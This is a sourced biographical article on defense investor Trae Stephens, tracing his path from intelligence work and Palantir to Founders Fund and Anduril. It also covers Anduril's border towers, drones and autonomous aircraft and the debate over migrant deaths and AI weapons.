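# Trae Stephens: his career from US intelligence and Palantir to Founders Fund and Anduril

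## Georgetown, an intelligence agency and Palantir, 2001 to 2013

Trae Stephens (born 1983) is an American investor and company founder who works mainly in the defense industry. He is a partner at the venture capital firm Founders Fund and executive chairman of Anduril Industries, which he co-founded in 2017. Anduril makes weapons, surveillance equipment and the software that runs them. Before either job, he worked for a US intelligence agency and then for Palantir Technologies, which sells data analysis software to intelligence agencies, armed forces and large companies. The investor Peter Thiel co-founded both Palantir and Founders Fund, and several of Stephens's Palantir colleagues later founded Anduril with him.

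Much of the information about Stephens's early career comes from interviews he gave years later. Other records support some of his account but not the rest.

### Georgetown and first jobs in Washington

Stephens grew up in Ohio and planned to become an investigative journalist. He edited his high school newspaper and wrote its "Politicks" column. *No Rivals* (Gabriele, 2025), a history of Founders Fund that draws on interviews with Stephens, dates his change of plan to September 11, 2001, early in his last year of high school. While watching footage of the attacks in his principal's office, he blurted out that he wanted to serve the country instead of becoming a journalist. He had been considering Columbia or Northwestern, but now he wanted to attend Georgetown, the university in Washington, D.C., whose School of Foreign Service prepares students for careers in diplomacy and government.

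His change of direction may have been less abrupt than he describes. According to Arena Magazine, he had spent part of eighth grade in Gaza and become fascinated with the Middle East there, so the attacks changed his choice of profession more than his interests. In the Georgetown University alumni profile *Trae Stephens (SFS’06)*, he recalls wanting to work in national security and learn Arabic, which made Georgetown a "natural choice."

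Georgetown rejected Stephens. At his mother's suggestion, he flew to Washington with a stack of recommendation letters from his teachers, sat on the steps of the admissions office and said he would not leave until he had spoken to the dean of admissions. It took about thirty minutes. He told the dean that he had perfect test scores, had never received a B and was first in his class, and that he did not understand the decision. The dean, Stephens told Gabriele, sighed and answered that "there are cracks in the meritocracy." Stephens left at the top of the waitlist and got in. This whole account rests on his memory.

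Accounts of what he studied differ a little. Gabriele gives his major as Middle Eastern Studies. The Federalist Society's *Trae Stephens*, a speaker biography of the kind speakers usually supply themselves, lists his focus as Arabic and Security Studies, which is compatible with a regional degree. Of the three, only Arena Magazine adds computational linguistics, the writing of software that processes human language. Gabriele describes his coding skills as self-taught. He may have taken a course or two and learned the rest alone, but there is little evidence that he was formally trained in the subject.

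While a student, Stephens worked in the political affairs office of the Afghan embassy, which had been closed since 1997. *The Last Days of the Afghan Embassy* (Gramer, 2022) describes its reopening in January 2002, shortly after the fall of the first Taliban government, at a ceremony attended by Hamid Karzai, then Afghanistan's interim leader. Karzai's transitional government took office that summer, and Stephens started college that fall. He says that he came to know several members of the Karzai family well, accompanied the president to meetings at the White House and read through briefing books with him. That is remarkable access for an eighteen- or nineteen-year-old, and Stephens is again the only source for it, though a small staff rebuilding an embassy from scratch might well have relied on a student.

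His other early post was in the office of Rob Portman, a Republican who represented part of southern Ohio, and he almost certainly held it during college. Gabriele and Marinova (2018), in *Founders Fund Partner Talks Privacy, Facebook, and His Time at Peter Thiel’s...*, both put the job after graduation, though Gabriele calls Portman "Senator" and Marinova calls him "then Congressman". Portman resigned from the House on April 29, 2005, to become US Trade Representative, according to the congressional biography reprinted in Infoplease's *Robert Jones (Rob) PORTMAN, Congress, OH (1955)*. A student who started in the fall of 2002 would normally graduate in May 2006, and even one who finished a year early would have graduated just after Portman left the House. Portman entered the Senate only in 2011, as Ballotpedia's *Rob Portman* confirms, and by then Stephens had been at Palantir for about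 three years.

The year of his degree is less certain. Georgetown puts him in the class of 2006, but 2005 also appears online, and the durations he gives fit 2005 slightly better. Gabriele says he spent nearly six years at Palantir, which he left around the start of 2014, so he must have arrived in the first half of 2008. He had spent the previous two and a half years at the intelligence agency, so he would have started there between the fall of 2005 and early 2006. Perhaps he finished his degree early and kept his class year, started at the agency before he had his degree, or gave a round number that is slightly off. Georgetown is the only source here with student records, so 2006 is the better date to use, though a class year is not quite the same as a graduation date.

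### Matching names at an intelligence agency

Stephens does not name the agency. He told Gabriele that he sat "in the basement of a concrete building doing natural language processing," which means getting computers to handle human language. His official Founders Fund biography, *Trae Stephens*, describes him as a computational linguist who built software for "Arabic/Persian name matching and data enrichment."

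Name matching means deciding whether two records in different databases refer to the same person. This is difficult with Arabic and Persian names even when nobody is trying to hide. Arabic writing normally leaves out short vowels, so a clerk copying a name into the Latin alphabet has to supply them, and a clerk used to French spelling will choose different ones from a clerk used to English. Some Arabic consonants also have no Latin equivalent. Persian uses a version of the same script, but Persian speakers pronounce many of the same names differently, so the Arabic Hussein becomes Hossein. One man can therefore appear under four spellings in a visa file, a bank record, a passenger list and a field report, and a search for one spelling will miss the other three records.

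A simple remedy is to shorten every name by the same rules and compare the results. For example, the rules could be to drop the vowels and then replace each doubled letter with a single one.

| Spelling in the record | After dropping vowels | After dropping doubled letters |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Muhammad | MHMMD | MHMD |
| Mohammed | MHMMD | MHMD |
| Mohamad | MHMD | MHMD |
| Mahmoud | MHMD | MHMD |
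| Gaddafi | GDDF | GDF |
| Qadhafi | QDHF | QDHF |

The first three rows correctly match because they are three spellings of one name. But Mahmoud, a different name, ends up with the same skeleton. In Arabic script the two names differ only by the letter that marks the long vowel in Mahmoud, and the first rule removes that letter. Gaddafi and Qadhafi, two common spellings of one surname, don't match, so a search for one would miss the other. A programmer could fix that by treating G and Q as the same letter and ignoring H after D, but every such change also lets in more false matches like Mahmoud, and in intelligence work a false match can put the wrong person on a watch list.

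More letters won't fully solve this, because many people share a name. Other information, such as a date of birth, a home town or a phone number, helps tell them apart. The "data enrichment" in his job description supplies it by adding to one record the details that another database holds about what seems to be the same person. This example only illustrates the problem, since his agency's method is not public.

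Some short profiles call Stephens a former intelligence analyst rather than a computational linguist. An analyst reads reports and assesses what they mean, while a computational linguist writes software that helps find and sort them. The linguist title has better support. The biographies at Founders Fund, Georgetown and the Federalist Society all use it, but they share whole phrases and evidently go back to one text, so they count as a single source. Gabriele's interviews add support by describing the same kind of work in different words. Stephens has also said elsewhere that he expected something closer to James Bond but spent about a fifth of his time running searches and merging database files. The analyst label therefore has some basis, since those are routine tasks for someone who uses data.

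### Palantir

Palantir promised that its software would remove this drudgery. Its product for government customers, then called Palantir Government and later renamed Gotham, pulled many kinds of data into one database where users could search, link and display it. The Intercept (2017) describes a 2010 demonstration in which the software charted the flow of weapons through the Middle East by combining equipment lot numbers, manufacturers' data and the locations of Hezbollah training camps. An undated Palantir sales document lists message traffic, field reports, spreadsheets and word-processor files among the sources that analysts could bring together.

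While Stephens was at the agency, Shyam Sankar, who later became Palantir's chief technology officer, gave him an early demonstration of the company's software. Stephens told his team that it would save him "probably a day a week of work." That matches the fifth of his time he says he spent on searching and merging, though both figures are his own. He pressed his superiors to consider the software, but they refused. He then wrote to warn Sankar that he might be wasting his time, since Stephens was making no progress inside the agency. Sankar wrote back "LOL" and asked what Stephens himself was up to.

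Not long afterwards, in 2008, Stephens went to Palantir's office in Palo Alto, California, in a suit, tie and cufflinks. Sankar had spent the night there on a cardboard box. That day Stephens met Alex Karp, the chief executive, and Matt Grimm, a future co-founder of Anduril. The company made him an offer that evening, and he accepted immediately. Marinova reports that Palantir had fewer than 100 employees at the time.

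His superiors' reasons for refusing are not on record. They may have had ordinary ones, such as the need for security approval of software that handles secret data, budgets fixed long in advance, and the risk that such a small supplier would fail. Stephens's own explanation concerns how agencies buy software, but he has given it for the government in general, not for this case.

An agency that wants new software can commission it or buy a finished product. To commission it, officials write down what the program must do, and the agency pays a contractor's programmers to build it, often for years before anyone can use the result. The agency gets a program built to its specification and may own the code. But it also carries most of the risk of failure, and when another agency has the same problem, the taxpayer may well pay for much of the same work again. With a finished product, the company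 has already paid for the development, usually with investors' money, and earns it back by selling the same program to many customers. The agency can try the program before paying, but it has to accept a design meant for other customers as well, and it depends on one supplier for changes and repairs.

In his 2018 interview with Marinova, Stephens argued that the government should be more open to buying products. He said that no rule prevents this and that the obstacle is how officials think, especially how they judge talent. He compared them to someone who has only ever seen high school basketball and sincerely believes that the best player in the gym is the best in the world. The comparison partly fits his experience in 2008, when a user inside the agency saw the value of the software but the people with the power to buy it did not. Stephens also had an interest in making this argument,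 since he had spent years selling such a product and was by then investing in companies that did the same.

Palantir fits this argument imperfectly, because its customers got a good deal of custom work along with the product. *Reflections on Palantir*, an essay by nabeelqu, an engineer who joined in 2015, after Stephens had left, describes two kinds of engineer. Forward deployed engineers worked at the customer's site, typically three or four days a week, and built whatever solved that customer's problem, quickly and often messily. Product engineers at headquarters then turned the useful parts into general software that the company could sell elsewhere. nabeelqu concedes that as late as 2016 it was not far wrong to call Palantir a services company. Unlike a traditional contractor, though, Palantir kept the general software and improved it with each new customer.

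On paper Stephens was one of these engineers. He told Marinova that titles meant nothing at Palantir, and that although his own was forward deployed engineer, his actual job was "to manage the sales pipeline," the list of possible customers and how close each one is to signing. This is plausible, because nabeelqu remembers that nearly everyone had the same title, a policy he traces to Thiel's view that people who can covet titles will compete for them. Stephens's official biography describes a broader job, in which he led teams working on growth in intelligence and defense and on expansion abroad, and also led "the design and strategy for new product offerings," while teaching part-time as an adjunct at Georgetown. By his account, roles changed about twice a year, so he may well have done all of this. But he described the job himself as "for the most part" business development, and no outside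 account describes the product work.

Recall's *Stanford Seminar* (2024), a machine-made summary of a talk Stephens gave at Stanford, says that Palantir's revenue grew slowly in the early years while the company reworked the product several times, and that Stephens moved into sales and eventually ran the sales force. The most concrete lesson he drew from the period, according to the summary, was that Palantir waited too long to hire a lobbyist, someone paid to argue a company's case to legislators and officials. On this view, a company selling to the government needs an insider strategy as well as an outsider one. The summary is not fully reliable, since it later mistakes Stephens for another Founders Fund partner, but the lesson matches his experience at the agency. His enthusiasm as a user had not been enough there, because somebody also had to win over the people who controlled the money.

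At the end of 2013 Stephens accepted an offer from Thiel to join Founders Fund. He had left Palantir by the summer of 2015, when it had about 1,500 employees.

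## Investor at Founders Fund and adviser to the 2016 transition

About two years after joining Palantir, Stephens asked Karp a question about Thiel. Karp replied that he would never let the two of them meet, because Thiel would like Stephens too much and "he'll try to poach you." Stephens and Thiel met in 2012, according to Gabriele, who heard the story from Stephens. After that they had breakfast whenever Thiel was on the East Coast, and Thiel assigned Stephens books to read before the next one. They shared a Christian faith and an interest in theology, and The Information also reports that religion brought them closer.

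In March 2013 Thiel told Stephens that Founders Fund was about to finish raising its first billion-dollar fund and that he wanted Stephens to join. Because Thiel had co-founded Palantir, where Stephens worked, Stephens could not tell whether this was "an order or an offer." He agreed to meet four members of the firm, Lauren Gross, Brian Singerman, Mike Solana and Geoff Lewis, while they were in New York. Gross asked why she was talking to him, and he said Thiel had told him to. When she asked why he was interested in venture capital, he said he was not really interested in it.

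He told Gabriele that the meeting "was a disaster," but in 2018 he had told Marinova that he "really enjoyed" his conversation with the group and so decided to join. The later account is probably closer to what happened in New York, because it is less flattering to him and because in 2018 he was a partner talking about his own colleagues. He may also have had a second, better conversation with the group before he joined. In both accounts, he had no prior interest in finance.

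The offer came on Thanksgiving Day 2013, more than eight months after Thiel's first approach. Stephens still knew almost nothing about investing, but he accepted. He expected easier hours than at Palantir, though they turned out to be no easier. He dates his start to 2014, and profiles that give 2013 are probably counting from the offer. Some also describe him as a partner from the beginning, but in November 2016 SpaceNews still called him a principal, a rank usually below partner. Marinova called him a partner in June 2018, so he was probably promoted between those dates.

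### Learning to invest

A venture capital firm uses money from outside investors to buy shares in young companies. Most of these companies return little or nothing, so the firm's profit depends on a few that grow enormously. A new investor has to learn to recognize them, and Singerman advised Stephens to hear 500 pitches in his first year. Stephens heard 504, or about two every working day. He told Gabriele that nobody has a reason to meet that many companies after the first year, but that with enough practice he could sometimes recognize a definite no within five minutes. Flexport and Qadium were the two that excited him.

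Flexport is a freight forwarder, a company that arranges the transport of other companies' goods. An importer bringing furniture from Vietnam to Ohio needs a truck to the port, space on a ship, customs papers and another truck at the far end, and usually pays a forwarder to organize it all. Forwarders had long done this largely by phone, email and spreadsheet. Flexport built software that let importers find their documents and track their shipments in one place.

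Stephens said he wanted this kind of business. He told Marinova that, coming from a "super bureaucratic background," he was fascinated by what technology could do for "really unsexy, broken industries." His other example was Blend, which makes software for processing mortgage applications. Freight and mortgages both require organizations with separate records to exchange a lot of paperwork, and he had spent part of his time at the intelligence agency merging database files. He was less enthusiastic about fashionable fields such as blockchain, which he found interesting as a concept, but in 2018 he thought its practical uses were still unclear.

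Qadium searched the public internet for devices that large organizations had left exposed. A big company or government department often has no complete list of its own machines, because someone sets up a server for a test and forgets it, or a newly acquired subsidiary brings its own equipment. Attackers can find such a machine by trying one internet address after another. Qadium did the same across the whole internet and recorded which devices responded. It then used registration records, security certificates and other clues to work out who owned each device, and warned its customers about any exposed devices of theirs. Matching devices to owners resembles the name matching Stephens had done at the agency, which may have been part of the appeal.

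Qadium fits Stephens's interest in neglected industries less well than Flexport does. Its customers were bureaucratic, but cybersecurity was crowded, and Stephens complained to Marinova that too many companies were competing for the same customers' money. He said he therefore looked for a completely different approach, and Qadium arguably had one, since it searched from the outside, as an attacker would.

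He also told her that companies selling cyber defense often reach a limit and then sell themselves to a larger one, such as Palo Alto Networks. In 2020 Palo Alto Networks bought Qadium, by then called Expanse, for $800 million. This was a good result for a startup, but it illustrates his complaint, because an investor who owned a tenth of the company would have received about $80 million, only 8 percent of a billion-dollar fund.

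### His case about defense

In the 2018 interview Stephens also explained why he wanted to invest in defense. During the Cold War, he said, the country's best engineers worked on national security, and when it ended the supply "kind of stopped." In his view, the United States remained very good at building complex systems but mostly improved the kinds it already had, such as fighter planes, while its adversaries concentrated on newer technologies such as artificial intelligence and hypersonic weapons, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound. He concluded that investors should fund people willing to work on these problems.

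The history is broadly right. US defense spending fell in the 1990s, many contractors merged, and software companies became attractive to engineers. But a shortage of talent may not have been the main obstacle. Palantir had good engineers in 2008, and Stephens's own agency still would not consider its software. If the government does not buy what new companies make, more engineers and capital will not help much.

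Stephens had made that complaint too. Marinova paraphrases a 2016 article in which he wrote that the government is terrible at building and buying technology, and that its failures represent trillions of dollars of waste. That figure looks too high if it refers only to computer systems. The federal government was then spending somewhat more than $80 billion a year on information technology, so it would have taken about twelve years to waste one trillion even if every dollar was wasted. "Trillions" is easier to defend if it includes weapons programs or spans several decades.

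He pointed to SpaceX and Palantir, which had done well with government customers, as evidence that the rules were not the obstacle. Both had gone to court first. SpaceX sued the Air Force during a long dispute over military satellite launches. According to SpaceNews, it won certification for those launches in May 2015 and its first contract under the launch program in April 2016, after its rival United Launch Alliance declined to bid. Palantir sued the Army over its plan to commission a new battlefield intelligence system instead of considering a finished product. Fortune calls the lawsuit a "long-shot," but Palantir won in October 2016.

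The Palantir ruling supports what Stephens said about the rules. A 1994 law already required agencies to consider commercial products, and the court found that the Army had not done so properly. But the two cases also suggest that selling to the government was harder than he made it sound, because few startups are in a position to sue a prospective customer.

While he was making these arguments, Stephens was looking for a defense company to back. Gabriele writes that he wondered why nobody had built a "defense prime" for the software era. A prime contractor holds a major contract directly with the government and usually hires other companies to supply the parts. Stephens met more than a hundred defense startups and concluded that none had the right approach. Gabriele does not say why, but judging by Stephens's question, he wanted a company that could eventually compete with the largest contractors,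 which most small suppliers do not try to do.

Stephens's rejection of all the defense startups is weaker evidence about the field than it may seem, because he was excited by only two of 504 companies in his first year. If defense startups had been as promising as the rest, he would still have had about a two-in-three chance of liking none out of a hundred. This comparison is rough because he chose whom to meet. In 2017 he stopped looking and co-founded Anduril, while keeping his job at Founders Fund.

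### The Defense Department transition team

Shortly before that, Stephens had a chance to present his views directly to the government. Thiel had supported Donald Trump's campaign, and on November 11, 2016, three days after the election, Trump put Thiel on the committee overseeing the transition. Views of Trump differed within the firm. In *Peter Thiel’s VC Partner Publishes a Sharp Critique of Donald Trump*, Lui (2016) reports that Lewis, one of the four people Stephens had met in New York, published a blog post that weekend about his fears of a Trump presidency. Stephens later told Marinova that he could openly disagree with Thiel and remain his friend.

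On November 23 Trump's office added Stephens to the "landing team" for the Defense Department. These teams gathered information about an agency and recommended policies and appointees to the incoming administration (Ambrose, 2016, *Trump Staffs Transition Teams for DOE and NASA*). Given the timing, Thiel may well have suggested him, but that is a guess.

Stephens was the team's eleventh member. SpaceNews reports that the team started with nine people on November 18 and gained a tenth on November 21. It later grew to 17, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Adds Three More Members To Defense Transition Team*. The table lists only part of the team, combining names and backgrounds from Federal News Network's *Trump DoD ‘landing team’ adds new name*, Inside Defense, Stars and Stripes and LittleSis' database page *Craig William Duehring*.

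| Member | Background |
| --- | --- |
| Mira Ricardel | Former Boeing executive and Pentagon official |
| Keith Kellogg | Retired Army lieutenant general, then at the contractor Cubic |
| Thomas Carter | Government relations executive at the contractor Elbit Systems of America |
| William Hartzog | Retired Army general and chief executive of Burdeshaw Associates |
| Bert Mizusawa | Retired general and former Republican congressional candidate |
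| Earl Matthews | US Army |
| Sergio de la Pena | Owner of a consulting firm |
| Justin Johnson | Defense budget specialist at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank |
| Michael Duffey | Director of the Wisconsin Republican Party |
| Trae Stephens | Principal at Founders Fund |

(Federal News Network calls Matthews a retired Air Force major general, apparently confusing him with another officer of the same name.)

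Some later profiles say that Stephens led the team. The claim may go back to The Intercept's *Peter Thiel Insider Picked to Oversee Donald Trump’s Defense Department Transition* (2016), which, despite its headline, says only that Trump appointed him "to help lead" the effort. Other evidence suggests a smaller role. He joined five days after the team began. Ricardel's name was first on the official list, as Defense Daily's *Trump’s Pentagon Transition Team Includes Former Industry Officials, Generals* reports, and the list was not alphabetical. Stephens told Marinova that the role was part-time and he was still working full-time at Founders Fund, "bouncing back and forth to help out." He may have taken the lead on technology, since he is the only person in the table from a venture capital firm or a technology startup, but "member" is the safer description.

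He said he had joined to make sure that the "defense technology ecosystem was protected" and that the new administration heard from technology insiders as well as defense insiders. He spent much of his time talking to people about particular offices in the department. One was the Defense Digital Service, which brings in software engineers, often from private companies, for short periods in government. Another was the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental, which the department had opened in Silicon Valley to buy commercial technology faster. The Obama administration had created both in 2015, so a new defense secretary could easily have closed them. Both survived, though it is hard to know whether Stephens's advice made a difference. The team also talked a lot about procurement, especially how the department could build better relationships with companies.

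His employer had money at stake in those conversations. The Intercept noted that Palantir, in which Founders Fund held shares, was competing for a $3 billion battlefield intelligence contract. SpaceNews pointed to SpaceX, which wanted more military launches. Founders Fund had put $20 million into SpaceX in 2008 and invested again in 2010 and 2015, and one of the fund's partners sat on SpaceX's board. Stephens was not alone in this, since Carter and Kellogg worked for defense contractors at the time. Neither outlet reported that he had intervened for either company. Still, the policy he favored, buying more from technology companies, would have helped both, and within a year he had his own company that would also benefit.

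Marinova asked him in 2018 whether he had come out of the experience optimistic. He said it was difficult to feel that way after talking to a huge bureaucracy. He was more convinced than before about some of the changes the department needed, and he hoped some of his contributions had been useful to James Mattis, Trump's first defense secretary.

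## Founding Anduril and the move from border towers to weapons

Around the time Stephens joined the transition team, Palmer Luckey phoned him about starting a defense company. Luckey had created the Oculus Rift virtual reality headset and sold his company, Oculus, to Facebook in 2014 for about $2 billion. According to Arena's *Trae Stephens on Rebuilding the American Arsenal*, the two men had been discussing the idea for several years. Their inspiration was Stark Industries, the fictional arms maker in the Iron Man stories. They wanted a company that would develop its own products and sell them off the shelf instead of waiting for the Pentagon to commission them.

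Stephens and Luckey had met in June 2014 at a retreat held by Founders Fund, an early investor in Oculus, on Sonora Island in British Columbia. Stephens had worked at the firm for only a few months. In a 2022 profile in The Generalist, a business newsletter, Stephens remembered Luckey as "super interested in national security."

The same profile gives a second origin story, in which Stephens searched unsuccessfully for a defense startup to back. He says he hadn't missed one, because "there wasn't a next Palantir or SpaceX." By 2017 he had decided to build one himself, and he pitched the plan to Luckey.

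The two stories mostly fit together, since the retreat explains how Stephens found his partner and the search explains why he stopped looking for someone else's company. The stories differ on who approached whom, which the two men may remember differently after three years of talking about the same idea.

The Generalist also suggests that Anduril might not exist if Luckey had stayed at Facebook. He left in March 2017, after giving $10,000 to a pro-Trump group. He says Facebook fired him over his politics, which Facebook denies. If Arena's date for the phone call is right, he was interested in starting Anduril months before he left, though losing his job gave him time for it.

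### The five founders

The founders incorporated Anduril on April 20, 2017, and began work on their first product on June 6. Luckey brought money, a talent for hardware and a method he had used at Oculus, combining cheap components with sophisticated software. After Stephens and Luckey presented their plan to Palantir's leaders, Stephens texted Brian Schimpf, who had run engineering at Palantir, to say they wanted him as a founder. Schimpf agreed a few days later and became chief executive.

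Matt Grimm, whom Stephens had met on the day of his Palantir job interview, became chief operating officer. Grimm had worked on a self-driving vehicle with Schimpf as a student at Cornell, and after Palantir he joined Mithril Capital, another of Thiel's investment firms. Stephens called him "the best person I know at starting a company." Joe Chen, a former paratrooper, joined the engineering side. The Generalist gives Oculus as Chen's previous employer, though some short profiles count him among the Palantir veterans.

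Stephens contributed the plan for a new prime contractor, knowledge of how the government buys, and access to people and money. Founders Fund made the first investment, in a round led by Singerman, the colleague who had told him to hear 500 pitches. Gabriele says the firm in effect started Anduril rather than just investing in it. Stephens also talked to early recruits, including Scott Sanders, who had just left the military. Sanders recalls in Sacra's *Scott Sanders, chief growth officer at Forterra* that Anduril had only the five founders and one engineer around the time they first spoke. Stephens says the first product was "totally Palmer's idea."

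Stephens has been Anduril's executive chairman since its founding, according to Arena. The title can't have meant much when the company had six people, but it gave him a part in management while Schimpf ran the company day to day, so he could keep his job at Founders Fund.

### Who pays for development

Anduril's founders planned to develop products with investors' money and sell them at a fixed price. The usual alternative for a new weapon is a cost-plus contract, under which the government repays the contractor's allowed costs and adds a fee. The two sides negotiate the fee from the estimated cost before work begins, and it normally stays the same whatever the work ends up costing. The Generalist puts the fee at 6 to 8 percent and says such contracts make up 38 percent of the Defense Department's total. It describes the fee as a percentage of the total cost, but US law forbids that arrangement,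 which would reward a contractor for every extra dollar it spent.

The incentive problem is therefore mainly in the estimate. At an 8 percent fee, a contractor with a $100 million estimate earns $8 million. If, before it signs the contract, its engineers find a way to do the job for $60 million, the government saves $43.2 million, but the contractor's fee falls by $3.2 million to $4.8 million.

After signing, the contractor has little financial reason to keep costs down. The table assumes an estimated cost of $100 million and an 8 percent fee. For comparison, it includes a company that develops the same product itself and sells it for $108 million in total.

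| Actual cost | Government pays, cost-plus | Company earns, cost-plus | Government pays, fixed price | Company earns, fixed price |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $60 million | $68 million | $8 million | $108 million | $48 million |
| $100 million | $108 million | $8 million | $108 million | $8 million |
| $130 million | $138 million | $8 million | $108 million | a loss of $22 million |

With a fixed price, the company keeps any savings and covers any overruns. If the government doesn't buy at all, the company loses everything it has spent, which is a serious risk in a market with so few customers. The government avoids paying for failures, but it may pay far more than the product cost to make. Cost-plus contracts make more sense when nobody can estimate the cost of an untried technology, because few companies would take the job at a fixed price.

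Stephens does not think every startup can copy this model. In Statecraft's *How to Rebuild the Arsenal of Democracy*, he says that if Anduril turned out to be the only success, many investors would lose a lot of money, and it might take another 20 years to get them interested again.

A new supplier also needs a way to sell to the government without first building an accounting department like Lockheed Martin's. Other Transaction Authority agreements help because they are legally binding but exempt from most standard procurement rules, including many on accounting and cost disclosure. Congress first gave NASA the power to make such agreements in 1958 and later extended it to the Defense Department.

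The department mostly uses these agreements for prototypes. Generally, either a company that does not normally work under the full defense accounting rules must play a significant part, or private parties must pay at least a third of the cost. If the prototype works and the department held a competition for the original agreement, it can order production without holding another. This lets a startup go from a test to a large order fairly quickly, but officials get less information about the company's costs, and rivals have fewer chances to challenge the award.

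The Defense Innovation Unit, the Silicon Valley office that Stephens had discussed during the transition, buys mainly through these agreements. By 2022 it had a $99 million deal with Anduril.

### Border towers and Lattice

In June 2017 Anduril began pitching border surveillance to the Department of Homeland Security, and it had its first tower in the field within six months. Its solar-powered Sentry towers carry several kinds of sensor. Radar works in the dark and measures distance, but an echo may not show whether a moving object is a person or a cow. A camera shows the difference in good light, while an infrared sensor detects body heat from both. Anduril's Lattice software combines the sensor data, marks and labels each object on a map, and alerts an operator.

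A Wired reporter tried the system in 2018. The article, *Inside Palmer Luckey's Bid To Build A Border Wall*, reposted by VRROOM, describes looking out over a valley through a virtual reality headset. A green box labeled "PERSON 98%" surrounded a distant figure, and another box, labeled "ANIMAL 86%," contained a calf. The percentages are the software's confidence in each label.

After trials in San Diego and Texas, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which includes the Border Patrol, gave Anduril a five-year contract for the towers. Privacy International's *Dual-use tech* values the contract at $250 million. CBP ordered $25 million worth of towers in July 2020 and another $36 million worth that September, so $250 million is probably the contract's maximum value.

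The border work made Anduril unpopular in Silicon Valley, where many engineers already objected to military work. Grimm later said that Anduril had never aimed to become "the border security company," and Stephens's original pitch supports this, although the company itself chose border towers as its first product.

Stephens calls Anduril's product strategy a "Trojan horse." Officials who are used to buying equipment buy a tower or a drone, and the Lattice software comes with it. He had good reason to think this would work better than selling software alone, since his own agency had refused to consider Palantir's.

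### Drones, munitions and combat aircraft

In October 2019 Anduril announced Anvil, a small drone that rams other drones. Lattice detects an approaching drone and suggests an interception, which the operator can approve by pushing a button. Anvil then finds the target with its own camera. This was a short step from the towers, because the software still had to find and label a moving object, but now it also guided a drone into it. A version with an explosive charge followed in 2023.

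Anduril's loitering munitions came from its April 2021 purchase of Area-I, which made Altius, a surveillance drone that launches from a tube. A loitering munition is a drone that circles an area until it has a target and then dives into it with a warhead. Anduril tested an Altius with a live warhead in September 2023. Government contracts had largely funded Area-I, so taxpayers had already paid for part of the drone's development.

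Anduril also moved into combat aircraft in September 2023 by acquiring Blue Force Technologies, which was developing the uncrewed jet now called Fury. In January 2024, the Air Force hired Anduril and four other companies to develop "collaborative combat aircraft," which fly alongside piloted fighters. Stephens told Arena that one pilot might give separate missions to as many as 20 of them, and that each would have enough autonomy to carry out its mission without remote control.

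Stephens says in CEOInterviews' *Trae Stephens on defense economics* that defense against drones and missiles has since become the largest part of Anduril's work. He complains that the United States uses missiles costing around $3 million to destroy much cheaper weapons. An enemy can exhaust such a defense by sending more of the cheaper weapons, even if every missile fired at them hits.

### Deaths within range of the towers

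O'Donnell and Guo investigated for MIT Technology Review why people were dying so close to surveillance towers (*The U.S. spent billions on border surveillance*, September 2026). They compared nearly 4,000 places where people had found human remains with the locations of nearly 600 towers. More than 1,050 people died within the advertised range of a tower between 2015 and early 2026, including more than 110 within range of Anduril towers since 2021, according to Newsroom America's summary, *MIT Technology Review investigation finds over 1,050 migrant deaths* (2026). The investigation also found deaths near towers built by Elbit Systems and General Dynamics.

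Anduril's share is about a tenth of the total. The company's count covers fewer years, and the manufacturers have different numbers of towers in different places, so the share does not show whether Anduril's towers work better or worse than the others.

The clearest case of a migrant dying within range of Anduril's towers is that of José Morales Bernal, who crossed into New Mexico within range of three of them on April 8, 2024. Landfill workers saw him before the Border Patrol did. He died of exposure 360 feet from the nearest tower. The case of Graciela Gómez Hernández, who died near San Diego in September 2025, is less clear. According to Newsroom America's *Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Occurred Within Range of Border Surveillance Towers* (2026), a General Dynamics tower stood one mile from where her remains were found, and an Anduril tower was 1.4 miles away behind a hill.

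Current and former Border Patrol agents and officials told reporters that software had mistaken groups of people for cattle and that there were too few agents to answer every alert. It is unclear from this account whether the software was Anduril's, because other manufacturers' towers also use AI.

Anduril replied that CBP operates the towers once it receives them, and that a death nearby does not mean a tower missed anyone. The second point is correct, since a tower may have raised an alert that nobody answered. CBP also presumably puts towers where people cross, so some deaths near them are to be expected. But it is hard to find out what happened in a given case. CBP has no process for checking whether a tower should have detected someone who died, and it typically deletes footage after 30 days, according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Investigation Finds Migrant Deaths Near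 Border Surveillance Towers* (2026).

### Stephens's case for AI in weapons

Stephens concedes that there is "moral ambiguity in building weapons systems." His main justification is deterrence. He told The Generalist that "the best way to prevent war is by being prepared for war." He thinks being prepared includes being able to replace weapons quickly. He pointed out to Arena that the United States fired about 1,000 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the first weeks of its 2026 war with Iran, though it had been making only a few hundred a year. An enemy that expects its opponent to run out of missiles has less reason to avoid a long war.

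Elke Schwarz, a professor at Queen Mary University of London who studies the ethics of military technology, objects to the incentives behind such companies. In an interview with the Carnegie Council, she says that venture capital firms push companies for speed and scale because the firms rely on a few huge successes. Weapons startups also want live conflicts in which to test and improve their products, and she thinks the result is a group of businesses that need war.

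Anduril fits part of this description. Its first investor was a venture capital firm, and Luckey said in 2022 that the company had equipment and staff in Ukraine. But an incentive to profit from war is not evidence that the company has caused or prolonged one, and governments also buy large stocks of weapons in peacetime. Stephens's deterrence argument is a partial answer to her, since a company can grow by selling weapons that are never used. But the argument is very hard to test, because there are usually several possible reasons why a war didn't happen. Cheap pilotless aircraft could also make it easier for a government to start a fight, because it would risk no crew.

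His second argument is that armed drones are precise. In New York News Alert's *Trae Stephens on the Ethics of AI Warfare* (2023), a repost of an interview with the journalist Kara Swisher, he contrasts them with mortars, which scatter shells across farmland and kill civilians. A drone's operator can see the target before striking it, which is a real advantage over firing blind. But precision only helps civilians if the operator has identified the target correctly. A label like "PERSON 98%" distinguishes a man from a calf but doesn't show whether he is a soldier or a farmer, and the border agents' stories suggest that the software sometimes fails to tell people from animals.

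When Swisher asked whether a human decides to strike, Stephens replied, "Yeah, absolutely. You want a human in the loop on these decisions." How much control this gives the human depends on what they decide. If an operator picks out a particular vehicle and the drone flies the last mile alone, a person has still chosen the target. In 2026 Stephens described a pilot telling an uncrewed aircraft to "go out and find me the thing and shoot at it." Unless the pilot confirms the target before the shot, that aircraft is an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, one that selects and attacks a target without further human action. Stephens also said the aircraft would send back information for the pilot's decisions, so he may have had such a confirmation in mind. But a pilot supervising 20 aircraft might have only seconds for each.

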